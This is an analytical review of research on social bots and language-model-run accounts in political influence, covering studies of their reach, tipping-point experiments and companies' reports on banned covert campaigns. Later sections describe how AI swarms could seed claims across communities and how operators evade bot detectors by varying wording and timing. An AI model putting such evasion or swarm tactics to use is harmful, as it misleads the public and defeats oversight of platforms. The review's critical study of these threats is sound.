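For *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2018), Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues collected all 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 unreliable websites between May 2016 and March 2017. In a random sample of the accounts that posted these links, the 6 percent that scored above 0.5 on Botometer posted 31 percent of the tweets. This means the average bot posted about seven times as often as the average person.

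To find out how much the spread depended on bots, the researchers built a network of 227,363 accounts from retweets made before the November 2016 election. They deleted accounts one at a time, along with every retweet an account had made or received, and counted the retweets and distinct articles that remained. They repeated this in different orders, starting with the most retweeted accounts, the most active or those with the highest bot scores.

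Deleting the most retweeted accounts, few of which were bots, reduced the spread of links the most. Deleting accounts by bot score was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles, and it was also effective at reducing retweets once about 10 percent of accounts were deleted. Shao and colleagues conclude that removing a small percentage of likely bots could almost eliminate the links. But if 6 percent of accounts in this network also scored above 0.5, deleting 10 percent would remove thousands of accounts that the study counted as human.

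Vosoughi, Roy and Aral seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They traced about 126,000 retweet cascades of fact-checked stories from 2006 to 2017. False stories spread farther and faster than true ones whether or not bots were included in the data. The result also held when they dropped every cascade that a bot had started, including people's retweets, and when they used a second bot detector. Bots sped up true and false news about equally, so the researchers attribute the difference to people.

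The two studies measured different things. If a false story would reach 1,000 people without bots and a true one 500, and bots add 30 percent to each, the false story reaches 1,300 people and the true one 650. The false story still reaches twice as many people, so the comparison by Vosoughi and colleagues would not change, although bots have exposed 300 more people to the false story. Shao and colleagues measured something closer to this increase.

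#### What deletion leaves out

Deletion can overstate the effect of bots. If a bot posts an article and 50 people retweet it, deleting the bot removes all 50 retweets. Some of those people might have seen the same article elsewhere and shared it anyway. Deletion also removes the retweets of any enthusiastic person the detector mistook for a bot.

Removing bots from the data can also understate their effect. Twitter's data linked every retweet to the original author, so deleting a bot that retweeted someone doesn't delete the retweets it prompted. Shao and colleagues found that bots were most common among the accounts sharing an article in the first few seconds, and that they tended to mention people with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. If early activity like this made an article look popular to people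 or raised it in Twitter's ranking, the human tweets that followed would remain in the data after the bots were removed.

The errors run in opposite directions, and the recorded data can't show which is larger without a comparison to a platform whose bots were actually removed.

*Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, a 2026 study of platform policies, tracked bots and people before and after platforms began removing health misinformation, reducing its reach or informing users about it. The number of bots and their activity fell after each measure, while the figures for people showed no consistent decline. If bots had been prompting much of the human activity, people should have posted less once the bots did.

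The evidence is weak, however, because the estimates for people are imprecise. After the removal policy, human activity rose by an estimated 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.28 to 0.78. The model's typical prediction error is 0.38, so the data are consistent with a sizeable fall or rise. The policies also applied to people's posts, so the loss of bots would not necessarily explain a fall in human activity.

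### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

The best evidence on exposure and opinion concerns the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organisation with close links to the Russian government. Its employees posed as Americans on social media and also ran automated accounts. Twitter later identified the accounts, so researchers did not need a bot detector to find them.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and matched their answers with the tweets in their timelines. As in the Dunn team's vaccine study, exposure meant that a tweet could have appeared in the user's feed, whether or not the user read it.

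In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Russian posts made up about 3 percent of the posts from these three sources, and a smaller share of the whole feed. The median user could have seen none. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. Most of the Russian posts arrived through retweets by ordinary accounts that people followed. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts mainly reached people who already favoured Trump.

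The researchers then tested whether people who saw more Russian posts changed their views more between April and the election. They asked people about eight issues, including a border wall and tariffs on China, and about political ideology. They also asked where people placed the two candidates on each, to measure how polarised the candidates seemed. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and any of these measures or voting. They estimated that the observed exposure changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points compared with no exposure, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

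A study can fail to find an effect because it is too small, so Eady and colleagues also tested how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of the 18 measures of attitudes and polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, that would be 6 points, so the study rules out large shifts but not small ones. One percent of the sample is only about 15 people, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of very heavy exposure. Exposure was also not randomly assigned, so other differences between users could hide an effect.

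The study measured attitudes and votes but not which topics people discussed. Eady and colleagues point out that a foreign campaign may also succeed by provoking a domestic reaction when people learn of it. The Russian accounts were the subject of news coverage and official investigation for years, and this drew far more public attention to them than their tweets had received from the median user.

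#### Russian holidays

Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, found evidence of an effect by studying days when the staff in St Petersburg were likely to be off work. Activity fell by 35 percent on Russian public holidays in the 2.9 million English-language tweets that Twitter had linked to the agency. American events are unlikely to follow the Russian calendar, so any change in American politics on those days might be due to the drop in posting.

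On 15 of these holidays between November 2014 and November 2016, the Republicans' implied chance of winning the presidency on the betting market PredictIt fell by about 0.9 percentage points, and the Democrats' rose by about as much. American holidays had no such effect. If the effect grew in proportion to the drop in posting, ending the operation altogether would have moved the odds by about 3 points.

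This is a better design than comparing heavily and lightly exposed users, but it is unclear why the change in exposure would move a betting market within a day. Based on exposure figures for the last month of the campaign, a 35 percent drop would mean 1.4 fewer Russian posts a day for the average user and no change for the median user. Almond and colleagues note that the agency may also have posted less on other platforms on holidays. With only 15 holidays, a few coincidences with campaign news could also have affected the result. They found no effect on the mood of English-language tweets, or on the odds for the 2020 election in the eight holidays they could test. Betting odds also reflect what traders expect rather than how people vote or what they talk about.

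### Paying people to follow a bot

In an experiment, researchers can randomly vary which posts people see. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, recruited 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random part of each group $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the other side, about six times the number of Russian posts the average user saw each day at the peak of the 2016 campaign.

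Before and after the experiment, participants answered ten questions about policy, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative). The researchers also paid participants to answer weekly questions about the bot's tweets, to check who was reading them. The table shows the estimated change on the scale, where a positive number means a shift toward more conservative views.

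| Group | Republicans following a liberal bot | Democrats following a conservative bot |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received the offer | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Followed the bot all month | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Answered some questions about its tweets | +0.31 | −0.05 |
| Answered every question about its tweets | +0.60 | −0.14 |

Republicans moved away from the bot's side. Democrats may have too, but none of their changes were statistically significant. The 0.12 estimate is the most reliable because it compares everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not.

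The 0.60 estimate is less certain than it looks because it attributes the whole effect of the offer to the 53 Republicans, out of 316 who received it, who answered every question. Dividing 0.12 by 53/316 gives 0.72, close to the published figure, which also adjusts for other characteristics. But many of the other 263 followed the bot and read some of its tweets. If those tweets affected them at all, the estimate wrongly includes their change in the effect on the 53.

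Bail and colleagues warn that people might ignore such tweets if they weren't paid to read them, and that they could not tell why Republicans reacted as they did. The bot repeated messages from prominent politicians, so the result may reflect dislike of those politicians. The backlash does not always occur. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from outlets on the other side reduced hostility between parties. Still, the Twitter experiment shows that repeated exposure to one side can move people in the opposite direction, which none of the spiral-of-silence simulations allow.

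#### Bots that approach people uninvited

Most real bots have to find an audience without paying for one. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports field experiments in which researchers randomly assigned users to be followed by a bot that appeared to share their politics, support the other side or be neutral. The researchers measured whether users blocked the bot, a response that the spiral-of-silence simulations leave out.

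*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) tested whether bots could make Reddit users more active. Accounts that looked either human or automated gave users symbolic awards. They praised some recipients for their logic, emotional sensitivity or moral integrity, and told others that they had won a random draw. The researchers then tracked how much the recipients posted, what they wrote and how other users responded.

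The awards did not make recipients more active or increase their impact on others, and random awards from bots could reduce both. They did encourage direct communication between users. The study concludes that people may resist such simple manipulation, but not necessarily bots that imitate human conversation. Researchers have begun to test bots of the second kind, for example in *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, which ran in early 2023.

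This comes closer to measuring public attention than an opinion survey does, since it tracks what people post. But an award recognizes people for what they already do, and the bots were not trying to start a new topic. The Korean portal study remains better evidence that fake accounts can redirect attention.

### When a quarter of the group is enough

The best-known experimental threshold is higher than any in the simulations. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each typed a name for it without seeing the other's choice. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not.

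Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, people working with them who always used a different name. Confederates made up less than 25 percent of the members in five groups and 25 to 31 percent in the other five. The smaller minorities all failed, with an average of only 6 percent of the other members using the new name at the end, while the larger ones all won over most of their group. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

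The largest minority that failed had 21 percent of the group and the smallest that succeeded had 25 percent, so the tipping point lay somewhere between them. The result also matches a model in which people remember about the last 12 names their partners used and choose the one most likely to earn them money. A short calculation shows where the tipping point comes from. Let C be the share of confederates and p the share of all choices that use the new name. Then p settles where

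p = C + (1 − C) × f(p)

Here f(p) is the chance that more than 6 of 12 remembered choices were the new name, plus half the chance that exactly 6 were.

If C is 20 percent, the equation balances when p is about 21 percent, so fewer than 2 percent of the other members use the new name at any one time. This kind of balance exists until C reaches about 24.2 percent. Above that, each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, and p rises until almost everyone uses the new name. In the researchers' own simulations, the tipping point for large groups was 24.3 percent. It would be lower if people had shorter memories.

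#### Why the figure does not transfer to Twitter

In the experiment, people lose money whenever they fail to match their partner, so they gain by switching names once enough partners have switched. They don't care which name wins. On Twitter, a person who ignores a hashtag loses little. Participants also have to choose one name over another, whereas Twitter users can discuss several topics at once.

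People in the experiment met each other at random and had to respond, so the confederates' share of the group was also their share of what people encountered. The 25 percent figure is therefore better compared with bots' share of the posts people saw than with their share of accounts. Bots wrote about 22 percent of the posts in Duan and colleagues' data, so their posts would have needed somewhat larger audiences than people's posts to make up 25 percent of what people saw. Most evidence suggests that bots had smaller audiences. The bots would also all have had to push the same thing, as the confederates did.

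Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 percent threshold to be universal. They say people emotionally attached to a convention may resist change more than their participants did, though their model suggests this would raise the threshold only slightly. They also suggest that governments could use the same dynamics by paying people to post online. The experiment shows that a committed minority can overturn an established habit and that a sharp threshold can exist, but it tested only one kind of behaviour in small groups.

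### Bots and the Black Lives Matter protests

In the most recent test, *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) looked for an effect of bots on the ties between people. They studied the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, collecting about 2.5 million tweets from the peak of the protests on 7 and 8 June. They then compared the retweet networks of the most connected accounts with the same accounts' networks in early May and early September.

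The researchers measured cohesion by clustering and by density. Clustering is the share of possible links between a person's contacts that exist. For example, four contacts have six possible links between them, so three actual links give a clustering of 0.5. Density was measured for links between people in each of 642 small communities. The researchers measured a person's exposure to bots by the number of links between that person's contacts and bots, and a community's exposure by the density of links between bots and people in the community. They left out a person's own links to bots because people choose those themselves.

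People whose contacts had more links to bots in June lost more clustering by September, and communities with denser links to bots lost more density. The result for individuals depends heavily on which variables the model includes, as the table shows for 3,291 people.

| What the model takes into account | Coefficient for bot exposure |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −0.282 |
| Baseline clustering | −0.028 (not significant) |
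| Baseline clustering and account characteristics | −0.040 |
| The same, plus support for the movement | −0.028 (not significant) |

Baseline clustering explains about nine tenths of the original relationship. The rest is small and only sometimes distinguishable from zero. The community result is stronger, at −0.87 without controls and −0.71 with them, but that model explains only 7 percent of the differences between communities.

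Li and colleagues also report that the loss in clustering was concentrated among supporters of the movement. They counted people as supporters if a language model rated their earlier tweets above the median. For individuals, the estimated coefficient is about −0.06 for supporters and +0.15 for everyone else, so bot exposure was associated with a gain in clustering among less supportive people. For communities, the difference between supporters and others is not statistically significant at any of the three bot score cutoffs. The difference for individuals also disappears when the September data include only tweets about the movement, although that check leaves just 714 people.

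The bot labels are a larger problem. The study labels 55 percent of the core accounts as bots, far above any documented estimate from pandemic Twitter. A stricter cutoff lowers this only to 42 percent. An account counted as a bot if it scored above 0.65 on Botometer and at least one of the researchers' own classifiers flagged it, but activists who tweet constantly during a protest could easily meet both conditions.

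The retweet pattern gives some support to this suspicion. The core had 27,221 accounts labelled as human and 50,982 labelled as bots. If these accounts had interacted at random, about 12 percent of interactions would have been between two humans and 42 percent between two bots. The study reports almost exactly those percentages. In the French and Catalan protests, by contrast, bots retweeted others much more than expected by chance but were not retweeted much more than expected. If the labels had little to do with how accounts behaved, we would expect random mixing, though real bots could also produce it.

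If many of the "bots" were activists, the study's exposure measure partly counts contact with the busiest protesters, whose networks would have thinned out after the protests even without automation. Bots may also have been drawn to the communities that were most active in June and had the most room to decline by September. The study found only a correlation between bots and weaker cohesion, not the causal effect stated in its title. Checking the labelled accounts by hand would be the first step towards explaining that correlation.

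## Accounts run by language models

Most pandemic bots shared other people's posts and seldom replied. In data from Duan and colleagues, 75.4 percent of the bots' posts were retweets. Such an account can make a tweet look more popular but cannot argue with anyone, so it depends on volume. Bots posted at least twice as often as people during the pandemic, according to data cited in *BotSim* (Ng and Carley, 2026).

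A language-model account uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to write its posts and replies. It can keep up an invented personality for months and answer each person differently, so it could influence people through conversation.

In the exposure formula, r is how much more often bots post than people, and f is the audience of a bot's post relative to a person's. Retweeting bots had a high r and probably a low f. If people followed and answered language-model accounts as readily as they do one another, f would rise towards 1. Rearranging the formula gives the account share b that bots need in order to supply a share e of what people see:

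b = e / [e + rf(1 − e)]

With r at 2.94, as in the data of Duan and colleagues, the share of accounts that must be bots for them to supply a tenth of what people see is 27 percent if f is 0.1, but only 3.6 percent if f is 1. The share needed could therefore fall a long way even if people became no easier to persuade. The 2 to 10 percent thresholds from the simulations would not fall in the same way, because the simulated people already treat a bot like any other neighbour, and better writing would only bring real bots closer to that assumption.

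Writing also takes less work than it did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used its language model Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. Other parts of these operations still take work. The operators of a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, which Anthropic linked to an Istanbul company, had to make each of its roughly 1,000 X accounts look normally active for a while before using it, and kept renewing the accounts' IP addresses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese law-enforcement operation that ran its own language models and still needed at least hundreds of staff.

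### Forecasts of AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known warning. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common goal in different voices, adjust to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. The agents might map a network's communities and introduce the same claim into several that have little contact with each other. Someone who saw the claim in different places would take the agreement as evidence, because the sources would seem independent. The agents could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked.

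Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. Their main evidence on reach is the Russian operation of 2016, which predates language models. They attribute part of its weakness to the limits of human staff, but that explanation is incomplete because the median user followed nobody who shared the Russian posts. Producing more posts for less money would not have changed that, although agents that could win followers in new communities might have.

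In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, who also worked on the swarm paper, cites Doublespeed as a sign that an industry is forming. Doublespeed is a venture-backed company that advertises control of thousands of social media accounts, though its advertising doesn't show that the service works. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

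Benign bots, which spread accurate information, could in principle counter malicious ones. In the BotSim simulation of 1,000 people, they kept believers in conspiracy theories from becoming the majority as long as there were at least 1.6 benign bots for every malicious one. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the two sides would be evenly matched, because outrage spreads more easily than civil argument and honest campaigners cannot pose as other people.

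### What documented operations reached

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on customers they have banned for running covert campaigns. Both companies rate the spread of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, from 1 to 6. A campaign in category 1 stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own accounts, while one in category 4 has reached mainstream media.

| Campaign | Accounts or sites | Measured reach | Scale | Reported by |
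|---|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's fake news network | About 70 sites, 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts | Little observable engagement with most content | 2 | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 X accounts | No evidence of spread to real communities | 2 | Anthropic |
| Russian-linked content farm, Rybar | X and Telegram accounts, many with tens of thousands of followers | 57 to more than 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | Top of 3 | OpenAI |
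| Defence of a Russian spiritual leader in an Argentine legal case | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers | Single-digit engagements on typical posts; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 | OpenAI |
| Pro-Russian campaign in Africa | Facebook pages, one with about 3,000 followers | Little on social media; articles on African news sites | Low 4 | OpenAI |

The Rybar tweets come close to a controlled comparison. An operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared, each on a different X account. The most-viewed came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the use of a model to write the text. Six tweets are a small sample, and views can be faked. On the Malaysian platform, for example, someone requested a million artificial views on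 the prime minister's account. Still, the audience seems to have come from the accounts rather than the writing, which suggests that a language model does not raise f by itself.

The two campaigns with the smallest social media audiences scored highest on the Breakout Scale because news sites published their articles. Many of the African articles carried the byline of a Dr Manuel Godsin, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. This route to public attention doesn't depend on the share of bots, since one convincing article sent to an editor is enough. Similarly, Anthropic found that material reached the largest real audiences where state radio and television carried it.

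Campaigns against American data centres had even less success. Stan reports that Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who checked X's claim about Chinese bots, found 59 accounts with 90 posts, all from January 2026, and no engagement. X's announcement about the bots received 3.2 million views, so many more people heard about the campaign than saw it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts of Chinese origin that pushed similar messages, also with no evidence of meaningful spread beyond their own activity.

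These reports probably understate what language-model accounts can do. The companies see only operators who use their models and get caught, sometimes before a campaign has built an audience. A more careful operator could avoid this by running a model on their own computers. The companies also have a commercial interest in showing that they catch misuse early, and OpenAI was itself a target of the data centre accounts.

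#### From being seen to being believed

A reply that reaches someone still has to persuade them. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory work in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs. People on a platform can scroll past a reply, unlike laboratory participants, who have agreed to take part in the conversation. In the experiment by Bail and colleagues, most of the Republicans did not answer every question about the bot's tweets, even though they were offered payment.

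If one in 1,000 people who saw a post started a conversation with the account, and one in ten of those conversations changed the person's mind, the most-viewed Rybar tweet would persuade about 15 people, and a post with 57 views would almost certainly persuade nobody. Both rates are invented. Software can hold thousands of conversations at once, so an operator could make up for a low success rate by starting more of them. That would require reaching people who don't follow the account, for example by replying under popular posts. The published reports don't measure how often such replies change anyone's mind.

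### AI-written posts on Weibo

*Speaking like Humans, Spreading like Machines* (2025) compares bots that post AI-written text with ordinary bots on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The researchers collected 289,351 posts and about 6 million comments on the war in Ukraine from February 2022 to March 2025. They trained a classifier on 161 known bots and 178 verified users, then applied it to 38,121 accounts and labelled 24,635 of them, or 65 percent, as bots. Verification status was the most important feature, so the classifier may have learned to treat ordinary unverified users as bots.

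To find AI-written text, researchers trained a language classifier called BERT on 28,436 texts from ChatGPT and two Chinese chatbots, Kimi and Doubao, and on 24,745 texts written by people. In 2023 and 2024, it flagged between 6 and 9 percent of the Weibo texts each month, averaging 7.66 percent.

The 7.66 percent figure could consist largely of false alarms. According to the published error counts, the classifier mistook 16.5 percent of the human texts (4,088) for AI and missed only 135 AI texts. (These errors imply an accuracy of about 92 percent, which does not fit the reported score of more than 0.97 on F1, a combined measure of accuracy.) Its false alarm rate on Weibo must have been lower, because it flagged only 7.66 percent of posts there, but nobody knows how much lower. The misclassified texts tended to be long, formal and neutral, as news reports often are. The flagged share also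 stayed flat over two years in which AI writing tools became much more common, as expected if it were mostly false alarms. The data begin about ten months before ChatGPT's release, so running the classifier on those early posts would give a direct estimate of its false alarm rate.

The researchers then removed the interactions of one group at a time and measured what remained of the network.

| Measure | Full network | Without people | Without ordinary bots | Without AI-writing bots |
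|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links between authors and commenters | 729,549 | 116,433 | 667,514 | 675,151 |
| Comments per hour | 25.5 | 4.1 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Average delay before a comment (hours) | 34.4 | 48.1 | 31.8 | 34.5 |

People's posts account for 84 percent of the links, ordinary bots' posts for 8.5 percent and AI-writing bots' posts for 7.5 percent. The study concludes that bots of both kinds are the main accelerators of viral spread, but removing people slows commenting by 84 percent, while removing either kind of bot slows it by less than 10 percent. The study also credits AI-writing bots with deeper diffusion, which it measures by the delay before people comment, but removing these bots changes that delay by six minutes.

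AI-writing bots and ordinary bots did appear to differ in one result. Comments shared slightly less wording with the posts they answered without AI-writing bots, and slightly more without ordinary bots. Both effects are small (0.15 and 0.28 standard deviations), and the longer, more standardised wording of the AI-labelled posts could have affected this measure. Overall, the study gives little reason to think that AI-written posts made bots more influential on Weibo.

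### Students running bots on a simulated platform

*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week competition in which students ran language-model bots during an invented presidential election. The 108 teams came from 18 Australian universities, and each worked for one of two candidates. The voters were 4,000 simulated citizens, also run by language models, who read posts, adjusted their opinions and voted at the end. Teams earned points when citizens who had read their posts changed their views, and for likes, reposts and places on the trending page.

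The bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60 percent of all posts on the platform. Each team could run up to 40 bots, so the average bot posted at least 1,600 times, or nearly 60 times a day. Although the students' software could hold conversations, many chose to post in large numbers instead. Seven of the 44 who described their final strategy said they had given up subtle influence for spam once they saw what the scoring rewarded. Likes and replies also helped a tweet rise in Twitter's ranked timeline, so operators on a real platform may be similarly tempted.

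Half of the students who answered the question found it easy to build a bot. Those with more than three years of Python experience found it easiest, and those with none found it hardest. This suggests that a small team with ordinary coding skills can run such accounts, though hardly anyone in the competition lacked those skills. The students also felt less guilt about spreading misinformation afterwards than before.

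The exercise provides less evidence about whether people can detect bots. Of 69 students, 40 percent thought they could tell rival bots from the simulated citizens, 27 percent found it hard and 32 percent were neutral. Vassar and colleagues report that 59 percent could not tell the difference, but that figure includes the neutral answers. Language models ran both kinds of account, and nobody tested whether the students' guesses were right. After four weeks of running bots, students were no more confident that they could spot them.

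The paper doesn't report how far the bots moved the vote. Much of the teams' effort would have cancelled out because they were split evenly between the candidates.

### Tipping points in groups of language models

The simulated citizens could also differ from people in how easily others sway them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with a version of the naming game in which a minority of about 25 percent was enough to tip a group of people. In each round, the software paired two agents from a group of 24 or 48, and each chose one of two letters. Agents gained 100 points for matching and lost 50 for failing to match. The prompt included the agent's own last few rounds but did not mention that it belonged to a group.

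Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other one. The share of these committed agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. In a group of 48, 2 percent is one agent, while 67 percent of a group of 24 is 16 agents, a majority.

The range is wide because the models developed biases towards particular letters. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, was about equally likely to start with Q or M, but by its third round it leaned towards M because it reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After one history it chose M 85 percent of the time, but after the mirror image it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Groups that had settled on the favoured letter resisted change, while Llama 3.1 groups that had settled on Q abandoned it even without any committed agents.

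The 2 percent figure therefore shows how unstable one letter was with one model, and its match with the low end of the simulated thresholds for social media is a coincidence. The committed agents also followed a fixed script, so the experiment measures how easily language models yield, not how well they persuade. How easily they yield would matter on a platform where many readers are also automated. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that language models still behave inconsistently in social simulations, which is a reason not to substitute them for people. The models Ashery and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have different tipping points.

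### Whether anyone could still measure the share

There is only weak evidence that accounts run by language models need a smaller share to shift public attention, but stronger evidence that they make the share harder to measure. Botometer relied on differences between the habits of bots and people, and methods for finding coordinated accounts rely on unusually similar behaviour. An operator can use a language model to vary the wording of posts and can also vary their timing.

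The effect on an estimate follows from the formula for detection errors. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of people as bots and used to catch 80 percent of bots, but catches only 10 percent of those run by language models.

| True share of bots | Share flagged if the detector catches 80% | Share flagged if it catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.75% | 5.25% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 35% | 7% |

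In the last column, an eightfold rise in bots adds less than 2 percentage points to the flagged share. Correcting for the errors would not help much, because the correction divides by the difference between the two rates, which is 0.05 here. A 1-point error in the flagged share would become a 20-point error in the corrected share.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) tries to detect AI-written text by pooling a text detector's results across users, periods and topics. A detector that wrongly flags 16.5 percent of human texts is nearly useless on a single post. If its errors were independent, fewer than one human writer in 50,000 would have eight or more of ten posts flagged. In practice the errors are not independent, since someone who writes formally will be flagged repeatedly. The method detected the artificial campaigns that Grimme planted in real data,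 and it found increasing amounts of AI-written text in posts about the 2024 US election. Some of that text may come from people who use a language model to translate or polish their own posts, so the share of AI-written posts does not measure the share of bots.

The companies that supply the models have evidence that outsiders lack. OpenAI could connect the six Rybar tweets because it had the prompt that produced them, even though there was no declared link between the accounts. Platforms can see logins and IP addresses, but they don't always share what they find. When X announced the Chinese bot farm, it named none of the accounts. Linvill found some of them only because X's screenshots showed a rare hashtag and Clemson had kept data from suspended accounts. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) used the same announcement to point out that American bodies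 that once tracked such networks, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center, have closed.
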